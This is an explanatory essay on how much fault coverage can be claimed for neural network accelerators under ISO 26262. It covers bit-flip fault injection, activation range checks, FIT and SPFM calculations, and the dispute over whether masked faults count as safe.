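Engineers may claim coverage only for the kinds of fault that a mechanism covers. In an example from part 11 of ISO 26262, the guidance on chips (ISO, 2018), stuck bits and short circuits cause the same failure, but a mechanism detects only stuck bits. Its coverage is the stuck bits' share of the failures multiplied by the fraction of stuck bits that it detects.

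The same reasoning lowers the coverage that can be claimed for many neural network protections. Suppose single flips cause 60% of an accelerator's dangerous failures, and errors in many numbers at once cause the rest. If a detector catches 95% of the single flips but has not been tested on the other errors, the evidence supports a coverage of only 57%. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, the misdetection rate measured on graphics processors was 8.66 times the estimate from single flips.

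Injecting several faults at once doesn't solve the problem by itself. Ruospo and colleagues point out that the possible fault patterns are practically infinite and that nobody has defined a statistically sound way to sample them, so the result may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Patterns recorded on a real chip are more realistic, but they depend on that chip and on how it schedules work.

### Unprotected memories and protected chips

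Many experiments flip bits in stored weights without error correction, although the memory that holds the weights is the part of a safety-rated chip most likely to have error correction. Omland, Peng and colleagues explain in *API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators* (2022) that protecting the thousands of tiny caches next to an accelerator's multipliers reduces performance much more than protecting its large caches. The remaining faults in a real product may therefore be mostly in circuits that weight-flipping experiments don't test.

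An engineer can't adjust for this by scaling down the measured failure rate, because error correction may remove mostly tolerable errors. In the beam test of YOLOv1, error correction raised the share of silent corruptions that were critical from 8% to 61%.

### Average results and dangerous confusions

The share of changed answers also does not show which answers changed. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) retrained ResNet-50 to sort traffic-camera images into 11 classes. They grouped the classes into vulnerable road users, other road users and background, and counted an error as critical if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, for example from pedestrian to car or from car to background.

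Up to about 41% of the wrong answers caused by flipped weights were critical. For flipped activations, the share was up to about 78%, because these faults most often made the network label objects as background. Two faults that change the same number of answers can therefore differ nearly twofold in how many critical errors they cause.

Even this result leaves out some of the hardest cases, because the researchers chose 100 images per class from those the network classified correctly without a fault. Classification also doesn't determine whether a pedestrian is in the car's path. In the simulations of Baidu's Apollo, all the critical faults occurred in fewer than 1% of the scenes.

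### A network that changes after the assessment

Ruospo and colleagues warn that even a small change to a network, such as updated weights, could change the result of a reliability assessment. They see no way to generalise from one network to another, so each needs its own analysis.

Geissler and colleagues' range limits can become outdated when a network is retrained. Across the layers of ResNet-50, the highest normal activation lay between 1 and 45 for everyday photographs, but between 1 and 19 after retraining on traffic images. If the limit for one layer should fall from 45 to 19 and the engineers forget to update it, a fault that changes an activation from 5 to 30 would go unnoticed. If a later update raised the normal range instead, the old limit would distort correct activations. The coverage that an assessor accepted therefore applies only to one set of weights and limits.

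### Simulating faults in the chip maker's library

Omland and colleagues, most of them at Intel, propose a way to estimate failure probabilities for a particular network on a particular accelerator. Programs that run networks usually call a standard library to multiply matrices, and the chip maker supplies a version for its hardware. The researchers modified this library so that it multiplies the matrices normally, then changes the result as a fault in the chip would have.

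For example, a small array may calculate a large matrix product in blocks of 4 by 4 numbers. In the researchers' example, a flipped bit in the cache beside the array affects at most two blocks before the chip replaces the cached data. Because the program recalculates only those blocks, the researchers could simulate hundreds of thousands of faults in ResNet-50 within hours, using an ordinary processor instead of the actual chip.

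They split the probability of failure into two factors:

probability of failure = exposure probability × conditional failure probability.

The exposure probability is the chance that the fault occurs while the program is using the affected circuit. For one cache, it is

1 − e^(−R × n × τ),

where R is the cache's fault rate, n is the number of multiplication instructions and τ is the time each takes. The conditional failure probability is the chance that the program then fails.

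Suppose an accelerator has 512 such caches, each with a bit-flip rate of 0.1 FIT and in use half the time. The rate of flips in caches while they are in use is 512 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 25.6 FIT. If 1% of these flips change the answer, the rate of changed answers is about 0.26 FIT, which an engineer could enter in a safety analysis.

Omland and colleagues measured only the second factor, so they did not get that far. They ran 24,800 images for each of several array sizes and found that a flip did less harm in smaller arrays. They caution that this doesn't make smaller arrays safer, because smaller arrays need more instructions and the time per instruction depends on the design. They also measured the change in accuracy, in which some errors cancel out.

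Permanent faults are harder because the result depends on which array the chip assigns to each piece of work. Ten small matrix multiplications can be distributed over 16 arrays in about 10^46 ways. The researchers therefore suggest calculating a best and a worst case. In the worst case, the program always uses the same 16 arrays, one of which is faulty. In the best case, the chip spreads the work at random over all 512. A given piece of work is 32 times as likely to land on the faulty array in the worst case as in the best.

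### A safety case for range checks

Geissler and colleagues start from the safety argument instead. They claim that checking the range of activations detects harmful flips, that correcting the abnormal values prevents most wrong answers, and that the remaining errors are no more severe than before. They combine these claims in a formula for risk, summed over all types of fault:

Risk = Σ P_failure × [(1 − P_detection) + (1 − P_mitigation)] × Severity.

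In tests on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet, using 32-bit floating-point numbers and one bit flip per image, the range check flagged 98.9% to 99.7% of the weight flips that changed a correct answer and at least 99.4% of such flips in activations. These rates are close to the 99% level of diagnostic coverage in ISO 26262.

For the second claim, they compared several corrections. Setting abnormal values to zero reduced wrong answers at least 38-fold. Ranger, which clips abnormal values to the nearest limit, was much less effective against bit flips in the weights of VGG-16 and AlexNet. The best corrections also prevented over 99% of the cases in which such flips made a network mistake a pedestrian for a car, the most common critical confusion.

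This is strong evidence for one type of fault. Nearly all the harmful weight flips hit the highest exponent bit, so the results don't carry over to 8-bit integers, which have no exponent bits. With ten weight flips at once, more than a fifth of VGG-16 and AlexNet runs still produced infinite or undefined values. Geissler and colleagues assume the system can detect these values and switch to a fallback or repeat the calculation in time.

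The safety case also gives no value for P_failure, which Geissler and colleagues treat as a fixed property of the hardware. A rough value can be calculated for ResNet-50, which has about 25.6 million weights, or 818 million bits at 32 bits each. At the flip rate assumed for Eyeriss, these bits would flip at about 16,000 FIT. In the experiments, 1.8% of flips made a correct answer wrong, which gives 290 FIT. A range check that catches 99.7% of those flips would leave about 1 FIT. But this assumes that the other 98.2% of flips are harmless.

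### May masked faults count as safe?

The table compares the range check with an error-correcting memory that handles 99.9% of flips. The range check raises an alarm for only 1.9% of flips, because most flips don't produce abnormal activations.

| Flips counted as safe | Dangerous without protection | Left by the range check | SPFM with the range check | Left by error correction | SPFM with error correction |
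|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,000 FIT | 15,700 FIT | 1.9% | 16 FIT | 99.9% |
| Half, by assumption | 8,000 FIT | 7,700 FIT | 52% | 8 FIT | 99.95% |
| 98.2%, as measured | 290 FIT | about 1 FIT | over 99.99% | 0.3 FIT | over 99.99% |

Depending on the case, the range check is either nearly useless or better than ASIL D requires. Error correction meets the SPFM target in every case, but it misses the 10 FIT target if no flips count as safe.

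The case for giving credit is that engineers of conventional chips already count a fault as safe if it can't affect the application, such as a fault in a debugging circuit that the product never uses. Efody, in *Whose fault is it?*, describes how to use a random sample to estimate what share of soft errors in a conventional chip are masked.

Measured masking is also better evidence than some accepted assumptions. Texas Instruments' *Assumptions of Use for Calculation of Safety Metrics* (2022) counts half of the faults in one chip's digital logic as safe, whether temporary or permanent, but none of the soft errors in its ordinary memory. The choice of assumption can decide whether a design passes. The 500 FIT accelerator had 9 FIT left under Texas Instruments' other default, which counts half of the soft errors as safe but no permanent faults. Under the assumptions for this chip, the accelerator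 would have 12.75 FIT left if 300 of its 400 FIT of soft errors were in memory and half of its permanent faults were in logic.

The case against treating masked flips as safe is that masking depends on the network's weights, inputs and task. A flipped weight that is harmless on one image may matter on the next, unlike a fault in a debugging circuit that is never used. Only 1.8% of the random flips changed the answer on the image tested, but one in 32, or 3.1%, hits the highest exponent bit. If every flip of that bit is harmful on some image, the dangerous rate is 500 FIT, not 290. Errors that don't change an object's class may also affect a task that needs its exact position.

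Counting masked flips as safe can also give a wasteful design a higher SPFM. Suppose a weight memory has a flip rate of 100 FIT, of which 2 FIT are dangerous, so its SPFM is 98%. If the designers double the number of bits per weight and the extra bits hardly affect the answers, the flip rate doubles to 200 FIT but the dangerous part stays at 2 FIT. The SPFM rises to 99%, the ASIL D target, although the car is no safer.

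ISO's guidance is compatible with both views. A note in part 11 allows engineers to consider "failure masking" at system level "when a justification is possible". The note doesn't mention neural networks or specify what would justify the claim, and part 11 is only informative, so other interpretations are possible. No assessor appears to have said publicly whether a network's masking qualifies.

Texas Instruments' *Special Considerations for Transient Faults* (2020) advises engineers not to reduce the base rate of soft errors by the share that is masked, and attributes this rule to ISO 26262. Engineers can still account for masking later in the analysis, by counting any masked flips as safe faults. The base rate for ResNet-50's weights therefore stays at 16,000 FIT. Reducing the base rate first and then classifying half of the remainder as safe could count the same masking twice.

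Efody's method suggests a sensible way to decide which faults count as dangerous. A fault doesn't count if it has disappeared from the circuit by the end of a test without reaching a safety-critical signal, but it does if it is still there and might cause harm with a different input. Most flipped activations wouldn't count because the chip soon overwrites them, whereas a flipped weight would because it remains in memory after the last test image.

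Credit is therefore much easier to justify for brief errors in activations than for errors in stored weights. For weights, a manufacturer would do better to correct errors in the memory and count every uncorrected flip as dangerous. If a manufacturer claims credit, it should show the metrics with and without that credit. ISO already calls for a similar sensitivity analysis when engineers have to estimate how a chip's failures divide among types.

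The newer documents on AI don't settle the dispute either. ISO (2024) includes random hardware errors in the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, but a worked example from BSI, the British standards body, on a network that recognises traffic signs assumes that these errors "are addressed elsewhere". Slides from the research group DESSERT conclude that TR 5469, the technical report for industry, still leaves a gap between safety standards and AI, although it points to fault injection as one source of evidence.

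### Who has the missing data?

Chip makers have confidential analyses of their chips, including the share of faults they counted as safe, and some have unpublished beam-test results. Carmakers and their suppliers know the final network, its number format, how long the car can tolerate a wrong output and which faults have turned up in service. Assessors know what evidence of masking they have accepted or rejected.

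Werling and colleagues describe how BMW combined hardware faults, software faults and performance limits in its safety framework and estimated the remaining risk by simulating hazardous scenarios. In such a calculation, a fault-injection result could be compared directly with the network's own mistakes. But the published examples are not fully realistic, particularly in their numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much of BMW's estimated risk comes from hardware.

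Some data may not exist yet. According to SemiWiki, a trade site, experts know which realistic failures to analyse in conventional logic but not yet in neural networks and their accelerators. Omland and colleagues' method could produce such data without revealing a chip's design to the public. A chip maker could give customers the modified library, and a carmaker could run its own network on it after every update. The carmaker would still need each circuit's fault rate to convert the results to FIT.
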